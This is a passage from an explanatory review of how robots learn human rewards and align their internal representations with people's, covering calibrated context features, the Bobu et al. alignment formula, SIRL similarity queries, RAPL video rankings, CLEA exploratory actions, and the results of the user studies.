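The robot selects the pair of paths for which it expects the person's answer to be most informative about the weights. Because its uncertainty is now concentrated in the underspecified features, the selected paths tend to differ in those features. The robot can also name one of these features and ask the person to focus on it. It then interprets her answer with β set to zero for all the other features.

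In simulations with two scenes, each with four relevant features and four distractors, the new starting belief gave 13.0% more normalized reward than the standard one after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, in a scene where a robot carried a sharp utensil near a person. The person had neglected both the distance to her and the direction the utensil pointed. When the diagnosis wrongly flagged a well-taught feature, the robot discarded what it had learned about that feature and started from a worse position.

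Explanations had a drawback in these simulations. When only one feature was underspecified, the robot's reward peaked after a few questions and then declined. The method keeps the length of the weight vector at most 1, so if the laptop's weight grows from 0.8 to 0.95, the length left for all the other weights falls from 0.6 to 0.31. The person's answers concerned only the laptop, so the robot had no evidence about how to balance the laptop's weight against the others.

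The user study showed no such penalty. Twelve people compared pairs of simulated paths for a coffee-carrying arm, answering ten questions for each of two tasks. In each task, either the laptop or the person was underspecified. The new starting belief improved the learned reward (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001), and so did naming the feature (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001). Combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest (p = 0.002). Naming the feature probably helped real people because they find it hard to weigh four features at once, whereas the simulated people did so consistently. Participants also found the questions easier to answer and reported a lower workload when the robot named the feature.

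The researchers again supplied the correct diagnosis, so the study did not test what happens when the robot's diagnosis is wrong. They also told participants what to want, and every participant began with a robot that had learned from the same simulated demonstrations. These choices left little room for participants to differ, which helps explain why the effects are so large.

Merker and colleagues compared the effort of answering questions with that of giving demonstrations, using workload ratings from the ASQ study. Physical demand was 3.8 out of 100 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations (p = 0.002). Overall workload was also lower for questions, but not significantly. The ratings came from two different groups of twelve people, and the researchers did not test which kind of input gives the better reward for the same effort.

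They also ran some of the learned paths on a real robot arm carrying a knife in a kitchen with a stove and a stand-in for a cat. When the distance to the cat was underspecified, a robot with the standard starting belief still carried the knife much closer to the cat after ten questions than a robot with the new belief did.

### When a feature counts only sometimes

Some features vary between demonstrations because their importance changes with the situation. A person may let a robot reach over a cold stove but want it to stay well away from a hot one. If the robot pools these demonstrations, distance from the stove looks underspecified, and asking about it will not resolve this because no single weight is right for both situations.

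Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that the person's priorities stay the same in such cases. She still values safety over speed, but distance from the stove matters less for safety when the stove is off. Their method keeps one weight per feature and learns a calibrated version of each feature, using a small neural network that takes the original feature and the whole state and returns a value between 0 and 1. This value should be the same at every distance when the stove is off and depend strongly on distance when it is hot. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features, so the person can change her priorities without teaching the effect of heat again.

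To train the network, the robot shows a person two states and asks in which one it respects a particular feature better. If the feature is distance from the laptop, she would pick an empty cup beside the laptop over a full one in the same place. She can also say the two states are equal, which teaches the network which details to ignore. Training uses the same kind of loss as feature traces and gives ties ten times the weight.

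The researchers asked 100 such questions for a single feature and 300 for three. They compared the method with neural networks trained on the same number of ordinary preference questions. Each method then learned new rewards from a few further comparisons. With five to ten of these, the calibrated features ordered pairs of states up to 15% more accurately. The paper also reports that they needed a tenth as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy, but this excludes the initial 100 or 300 questions. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features. When it affected only one, the researchers assumed that the user could say which, and the simulated users answered with little noise.

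The learned features sometimes failed when context should have switched them off, as when the stove was cold or the cup was empty. The researchers blame random sampling. In their simulations, the stove's heat could take any value from 0 to 1, and distance from the stove stopped mattering only at exactly 0. Random questions would almost never show the network a stove that was completely off, which is the case that motivates the method. The researchers did not see this failure in their user study, where heat took a few fixed levels.

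A person could also create the missing examples herself. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* describes an extended reality interface in which she can swap an empty cup for a full one without changing the robot's path. If her judgment of the path changes, the cup's contents must be the reason.

In their user study, mentioned earlier, twelve participants taught a robot how far they wanted it to stay from a person while holding a sharp utensil, and from a stove. They rated the features trained on 25, 50 or 100 answers above the original feature, which ignored context (p < 0.05). Fifty answers gave better ratings than 25, but 100 gave no significant further improvement, so about 50 questions may be enough to teach one feature.

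Six of the twelve participants broadly agreed on how sharpness should affect the distance from a person, and the other six described five different variations. Seven agreed about the stove, and the other five each wanted something different. A language model that always gave the most common preference would have been right for only about half of the participants.

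## Aligning a robot's whole representation with a person's

Feature traces, labels and language repair a robot's feature list one feature at a time. In their 2024 review, *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues set the broader goal of making the robot's whole representation match the person's. A robot's representation is the form in which it encodes a situation before it evaluates or acts.

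### Two encodings of one scene

A person sees and hears a scene, while a robot receives joint angles, camera images and estimates of where the objects are, so their observations, o_H and o_R, differ. The person forms a representation, φ_H(o_H), by attending to what matters for the task and ignoring much of the rest. The robot computes its own representation, φ_R(o_R).

She judges the robot by φ_H, but the robot interprets her reaction as if she had judged it by φ_R. That is why the robot misread the push around the laptop, which was part of φ_H but missing from φ_R. Copying her actions without learning a reward does not avoid the problem, because a robot that ignores laptops would also copy her swing to the side on tables where there is nothing to avoid. Bobu and colleagues call it unreasonable to assume that the two representations will match naturally. They define the problem as a search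 for the robot representation with the highest alignment ψ:

φ_R* = arg max ψ(φ_R, φ_H)

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

F is a matrix that translates the robot's numbers into the person's, using only multiplication and addition. The first term is the error that remains after the best possible translation, summed over all sequences of states. The second term adds a penalty of λ for each number in the robot's representation.

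This simple kind of translation is useful for learning rewards. Suppose that φ_H = Fᵀφ_R exactly and that the person's reward is a weighted sum of the things she notices, w·φ_H. Then w·φ_H = (Fw)·φ_R, so the robot can represent her reward by applying the weights Fw to its own representation, φ_R. Because this works for every w, the robot could learn any reward of this form without a new feature.

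For example, suppose there are three states, with the cup 30 cm to the left of a laptop, directly above it, and 30 cm to the right. The person notices only closeness to the laptop, which is 0, 1 and 0 in these states, and λ = 0.01.

| Robot's representation | Error after the best translation | ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the laptop as a percentage (0, 100, 0) | 0 | −0.01 |
| The same, plus closeness to a lamp | 0 | −0.02 |
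| Cup's position relative to the laptop in cm (−30, 0, 30) | 1 | −1.01 |

The cup's position is enough to calculate closeness, but no multiple of the positions −30, 0 and 30 comes near the closeness values 0, 1 and 0. A neural network could learn the conversion, but it would need more examples. Taken literally, the formula is also too strict because it has no constant term. It would give distance from the laptop (30, 0, 30) the same error as position, although a reward could use distance just as well as closeness when all paths last equally long.

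### Four criteria for a good representation

The formula comes from four criteria. A representation should capture everything that matters for the task. A cleaning robot that represents only how much dust it collects can dump the dust out and sweep it up again, because its representation omits the dust it puts down. The representation should also leave out what does not matter, since a robot that represents the lamp may learn from a coincidence that the lamp matters. The error term covers the first requirement, and the penalty λ covers the second.

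The formula allows only linear translations because teaching the representation should take little human time and effort. Without noise, determining the translation takes about six labelled scenes for a representation of six numbers, and about 2,000 for a raw recording of 2,000 numbers.

Finally, the user should be able to understand the representation. The formula has no term for this, but Bobu and colleagues expect it to follow with little extra work, because a robot that can translate its representation into the user's terms can label scenes with the translation and show them to her. She would still need the translation in a form she can read, such as words or pictures.

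They concede that they offer no practical way to solve the formula, because there are far too many possible representations to search and φ_H is in the person's head. Instead, they use the formula as a standard for comparing methods.

| Representation | What it captures | Size | Who can read it | Where people's effort goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Everything the sensors record | Very large | Nobody | Giving many varied demonstrations |
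| Feature list | What someone listed or taught | One number per feature | The user | Adding and correcting features |
| Embedding learned without human answers | Possibly the wrong things | Small | Perhaps the designer | Inventing training tasks |
| Embedding learned from human answers | More of what people care about | Small | Perhaps the designer | Answering questions |
| Graph of objects and relations | What the graph contains | Up to 45 links for ten objects | The user | Building and maintaining the graph |

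The numbers in an embedding do not necessarily mean anything on their own. An autoencoder can produce an embedding without human answers by compressing an observation into a few numbers and then trying to rebuild the observation from them. The numbers that help most with rebuilding are not necessarily the ones people care about. For example, a cup's tilt changes only a few pixels of a picture, but it can determine whether the coffee spills.

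The review mainly concludes that more structure gives better alignment but requires more human effort. The evidence for this is thin. In a 2022 study cited by the review, Tucker, Zhou and Shah found that embeddings trained with human task data were up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. In the experiments with feature traces, expert-taught features had about a third of the error of raw observations, but noisy features did no better than raw observations. Nobody measured the alignment of graphs. In the comparisons that Bobu and colleagues recalculated with their own formula, φ_H, which stands for the person's representation, was a set of formulas that researchers had written. Those comparisons show how well a robot recovers known features, which is easier than matching what is in someone's head.

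### Asking which two behaviours are alike

Feature traces require a person to know her features and teach each one separately. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) drops this requirement. The robot shows her three trajectories and asks which two are most alike. Two paths that both stay low and far from the laptop should count as alike even if one goes left and the other right, so her answers give the robot information about her features without her having to name them.

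A network φ turns each trajectory into an embedding, and d is the squared distance between two embeddings. If she picks P₁ and P₂ as the similar pair and leaves out N, the loss for that answer is

L = max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₂, P₁) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0)

Training minimizes this loss, which pulls the similar pair together and pushes N away until it is at least a margin α further from P₁ than P₂ is. Suppose α = 1 and the embeddings are (0, 0) for P₁, (1, 0) for P₂ and (0, 1) for N. P₁ is equally far from P₂ and N, so the loss is 1. If training moves N to (0, 2), the loss falls to 0 and this answer has no further effect.

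The robot then learns a particular person's reward on top of the embedding by asking which of two paths she prefers. The embedding should carry over to other people and tasks, because the similarity question is not about what anyone wants.

Bobu and colleagues first tested this with simulated people, in a small grid world and on a simulated seven-jointed arm. Each path of the arm was 2,037 numbers long, and the true features were height above the table, the cup's angle, and closeness to a laptop and to a person. They trained the embedding on 100 to 1,000 answers to similarity questions, then checked how well a linear map could recover the true features from it and how well the robot could learn 20 new rewards from it.

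With 100 answers to similarity questions, the method beat the alternatives in the grid, but on the arm it did no better than an untrained network. It pulled ahead on the arm only with more answers, and the next amount tested was 500. The alternatives included an autoencoder and networks trained on the same number of preference answers. The networks trained on preferences often did worse than an untrained network, probably because they had learned coincidences in the training data. Experts taught the same four features reasonably well with about ten traces each, so the method seems to need more answers than traces, though each answer takes the person less effort.

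Ten people from the campus then each answered 100 similarity questions about a simulated arm, with only the table and the laptop to consider. The researchers trained one embedding on all 1,000 answers. They also assigned each person a preference, such as keeping the arm high because of smoke in the kitchen, and collected 100 preference answers.

A linear map recovered the two features from the embedding with about half the error it had on an untrained network (p < 0.0001). The embedding also predicted people's preferences better than the untrained network did (p = 0.025). This held when the researchers left a person's own similarity answers out of training (p = 0.043), and more strongly when a program gave the preference answers (p < 0.001). The gains were much smaller than in the simulations, and after a correction for the three preference tests, only the result with the program's answers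 would remain significant. As in the trace experiments, beating an untrained network is weak evidence, though here the untrained network had been the best realistic alternative in simulation.

Some participants struggled to weigh the two features against each other. Suppose path A is low and near the laptop, B is high and near the laptop, and C is low and far from it. Whether A is more like B or C depends on whether height or distance from the laptop matters more. Similarity answers can therefore depend on preferences, which the method was meant to avoid. The researchers also admit that by explaining the two features beforehand, they almost "engineered" what participants noticed.

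### Aligning camera images through preferences

The arm in those experiments received positions as numbers, whereas *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses video. Its method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), starts with a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and retrains only the last layer on a person's rankings of robot videos.

They take their definition of alignment from Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023). For any three videos, a representation determines whether the first is closer to the second or to the third. Two representations align if they agree on all such triples. Nobody can check them all, so RAPL uses a sample. If a person ranks video i above j and j above k, the method assumes that j is more like i than k is, with probability

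P = e^(−d(i, j)) / (e^(−d(i, j)) + e^(−d(i, k)))

The distance d comes from optimal transport, which matches the frames of one video to the frames of the other at the lowest total cost. Suppose each video has two frames. Matching first with first costs 0.1 and second with second costs 0.2, while the crossed matches cost 0.9 and 0.8. Each frame carries half the weight, so the straight matching costs 0.15 and the crossed one 0.85, and d is the lower value, 0.15. The follow-up paper prints d with a minus sign, which would make very different videos count as similar. The minus sign should appear only in the reward.

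The robot matches a new video to one the person likes, and the reward is minus the distance between them. In the simulations, it used the closest of ten such videos. Computing the reward this way involves no learning, so the robot uses all of the person's rankings to learn which visual details matter.

However, the matching ignores the order of the frames. A video played backwards matches the original perfectly, so RAPL cannot learn that someone wants the cup on the table before the plate unless the order is visible in individual frames. The rankings also reflect only how far a video is from a good one, and they come from one person's preference in one task. The representation may lose details that matter to that person in other tasks, whereas similarity questions are meant to preserve them.

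Tian and colleagues first tested RAPL with simulated rankings, on a task where a robot arm had to push objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, the robot succeeded in about 70% of attempts using RAPL's reward, similar to its success with the true reward, while every alternative stayed near 10%. The alternatives included the standard method of training a network to predict the reward directly from the same rankings, which improved only a little with 300 rankings. RAPL still reached about 58% with 50 rankings and 45% with 25. A representation trained on videos of one brand of arm also worked on another brand.

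In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) moved RAPL to a real robot arm. They trained the robot on 100 demonstrations for each of three tasks, some good and some bad. A user wanted it to lift a cup by the handle, hold a bag of chips by its edge, and pick up a fork by the handle before placing it gently in a bowl. She ranked 20 sets of videos per task. RAPL learned a reward from her rankings and used it to rank 200 more sets, and the researchers adjusted the robot's behaviour to fit RAPL's rankings. The user then judged the robot in 15 new arrangements of the objects. The table gives the share she judged good.

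| Source of the rankings | Human rankings per task | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (robot before adjustment) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Standard reward network | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Standard reward network | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pretrained model R3M, no retraining | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Pretrained model MVP, no retraining | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
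| Human only | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

RAPL averaged 0.67 over the three tasks, matching the average from 100 human rankings with a fifth of the feedback. With 15 trials per task, though, a difference of 0.1 is one or two trials. Tian and colleagues report that 200 rankings for a single task take about a day, so 20 would take about a tenth of that. The 100 demonstrations also took human effort.

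### Learning from what people try out

Similarity questions and video rankings are extra work that a person has to do before the robot is useful to her. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, look for the same information in something people do anyway. Someone customising a robot browses possible behaviours, tries those that look interesting and ignores the rest.

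In one study, 25 people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps find things in a room, such as one showing that the robot was searching. Each signal combined a video on the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement, chosen from thousands of options. Participants could answer questions about sets of three options or browse up to 100 at a time and test any of them on the robot. They tested 73 options each on average. Each test took about nine seconds, while each answer to a question took 27.

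The method, CLEA, uses the same loss as SIRL. Each triple contains two options that the person tried and one she ignored, or two she ignored and one she tried. The loss treats the two from the same group as similar and the third as the odd one out. If she tries five of 100 options, there are 23,275 possible triples, and in 22,325 of them (96%) the similar pair is two ignored options. She may have ignored them for different reasons, or scrolled past without looking, so much of this data is weak evidence of similarity. The researchers rely on pooling many people's choices to average out the noise. Participants often tried options that seemed unrelated to what they ended up wanting, but the pooled data still helped predict what other people liked.

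The researchers tested the embeddings on 42 new people, each of whom ranked ten sets of five behaviours. They compared three versions of CLEA with an untrained network, two kinds of autoencoder and large pretrained models, using measures based on the review's four criteria.

| Criterion | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How often a neural network trained on the embedding predicted a person's other choices | CLEA with an autoencoder was best for video and sound; for head movements, two CLEA versions tied with the untrained network |
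| Simplicity | How quickly a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers matched the person's preference | A CLEA version was best in 13 of 15 tests |
| Minimality | The same, with only eight numbers | A CLEA version was best for all three kinds of signal |
| Explainability | How close a person's favourite was to an example from the first study | A CLEA version was best for all three |

CLEA without an added autoencoder did best in only one of the 15 simplicity tests, and the best addition varied with the kind of signal. An autoencoder could also hurt, because fear and excitement can involve nearly the same head movements. The autoencoder then stores them close together, although people treat them as very different.

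Dennler and colleagues point out that CLEA depends on curiosity, and people who already know their robot may stop trying things. It also needs behaviours that people can judge from a quick preview, which is easier for a beep than for the path of an arm. Browsing takes no extra work from the person, but someone has to build the library of behaviours first.

### A shared vocabulary

Psychologists and neuroscientists compared representations long before roboticists did. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, by Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025), brings together work from cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. Bobu and Peng are among its co-authors.

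The paper describes every comparison using the same five parts: the two systems, the stimuli both receive, the measurements of their responses, the embeddings computed from those measurements, and a function that scores how well the embeddings agree. In SIRL, for example, the stimuli are trajectories, and the human measurements are choices among three trajectories. The paper also treats measuring alignment, bringing two representations into a common space, and changing one system to resemble the other as separate tasks. The review's formula measures alignment and finds a translation between the representations, while SIRL, RAPL and CLEA change the robot.

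Representational similarity analysis is a widely used measure from neuroscience. Researchers take a set of stimuli, work out how similar each pair is within each of the two systems, and correlate the two lists of similarities. They don't need to translate between the systems, so they can compare a brain scan with a neural network.

The right alignment measure depends on how a robot uses its representation. Suppose a person represents three paths by closeness to the laptop and height, as A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2), so she sees A as more similar to B than to C. A robot uses the same features but multiplies closeness by ten, which moves B to (10, 0) and makes A more similar to C. This robot is perfectly aligned under the review's linear formula, because dividing by ten recovers her numbers exactly, but misaligned under a comparison of triples. The linear measure suits a robot that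 fits reward weights, because it can correct the scale by itself. RAPL uses the distances directly as its reward, so the wrong scale produces the wrong behaviour.

### Would a large pretrained model do?

The results so far suggest that large models trained on images and text don't represent what people care about well enough to be used unchanged. In Tian and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, unmodified R3M and MVP improved the robot's performance on the cup task but had no effect or made it worse on the other tasks. In simulation, the two models' rewards were almost uncorrelated with the true reward. Dennler and colleagues found that large pretrained models did worse than the best CLEA version in all 15 simplicity tests.

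R3M and MVP date from 2022, so newer models may do better than these results suggest. RAPL itself starts from a pretrained network and would probably need far more rankings without one. Pretrained models may well contain the right information without separating out the part that matters to this person in this task. That fits Debole and colleagues' finding that an expert's labels gave better concepts than vision-language models did.

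Large models also do not have to replace explicit features, since they can write them, as in feature editing by language.

### What the user cannot read

A learned embedding is harder to inspect than a feature list. With SIRL, this is because the loss depends only on distances, which stay the same when the embedding is rotated. Suppose one trained network stores closeness to the laptop, c, and height, h, while another stores (c + h)/√2 and (c − h)/√2. Both fit every answer equally well, but no single number in the second network represents height, so a user who wants the robot to ignore height cannot do it by deleting one number.

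A robot could recover height by dividing the difference between the two numbers by √2, and it would need only a few labelled scenes to learn this formula. It can therefore add named features on top of an embedding. But the person then has to supply names and labels, which similarity questions were meant to avoid.

Dennler and colleagues also propose explaining a robot's choice by showing the most similar behaviour from earlier users. They measured how close those examples were, but did not test whether the examples helped anyone understand the robot. A person could also correct the robot by answering more questions, but she would not know how many it would take or what else her answers would change.

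### Whose representation?

"The person's representation" implies one person with one representation. When there are several people, Bobu and colleagues suggest combining everyone's features, learning each person's separately, or starting from the combined set and specialising it. Combining is inefficient if people have little in common. If ten people share two features and each also cares about two that no one else does, the combined list has 22 features, but no one needs more than four.

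Pooled answers can also contradict each other. If six people find paths A and B most alike and four choose A and C, a shared embedding can satisfy only one group. The SIRL study found that an embedding trained on nine people worked nearly as well for the tenth, but all ten had heard the same two features explained. The CLEA result is better evidence that people can share an embedding, because nobody told the 25 designers or the 42 later participants what to care about. Agreement may be weaker where the stakes differ, as in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study of sharp utensils and stoves.

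People may also be unable to name the features they care about. Similarity questions and exploratory browsing were both designed to spare them from doing so, but both still rely on people noticing a feature when it appears. Someone who has never thought about liquid near electronics may call a path over a phone and a path over a book similar, and the embedding will then treat them as similar too.

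### What the person does not notice

A robot may sense things that a person cannot. Suppose it has an infrared camera and can tell that a stove is still hot. If heat is not part of φ_H, the review's formula adds a penalty of λ for storing it and no benefit, so the best-aligned robot would leave it out.

The reward and the rest of the robot don't have to use the same representation. In the simulations by Tian and colleagues, the network that chose the robot's movements received the full state of the scene, and only the reward used the aligned representation. A robot can use everything it senses to avoid collisions or plan a grasp while judging the result by what the person cares about.

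This does not help if the missing information should change the person's judgement. Someone who knew that the stove was hot would not want a plastic bowl on it. For this case, Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot teach the person, for example by showing her scenes labelled with what it has noticed. The two could then build a shared representation by taking turns, though the paper describes no experiment with this.

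Models can also learn from little data without matching people. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared how well 491 computer vision models learned from a few examples, and found that the models most like people and those least like people both did better than the ones in between.
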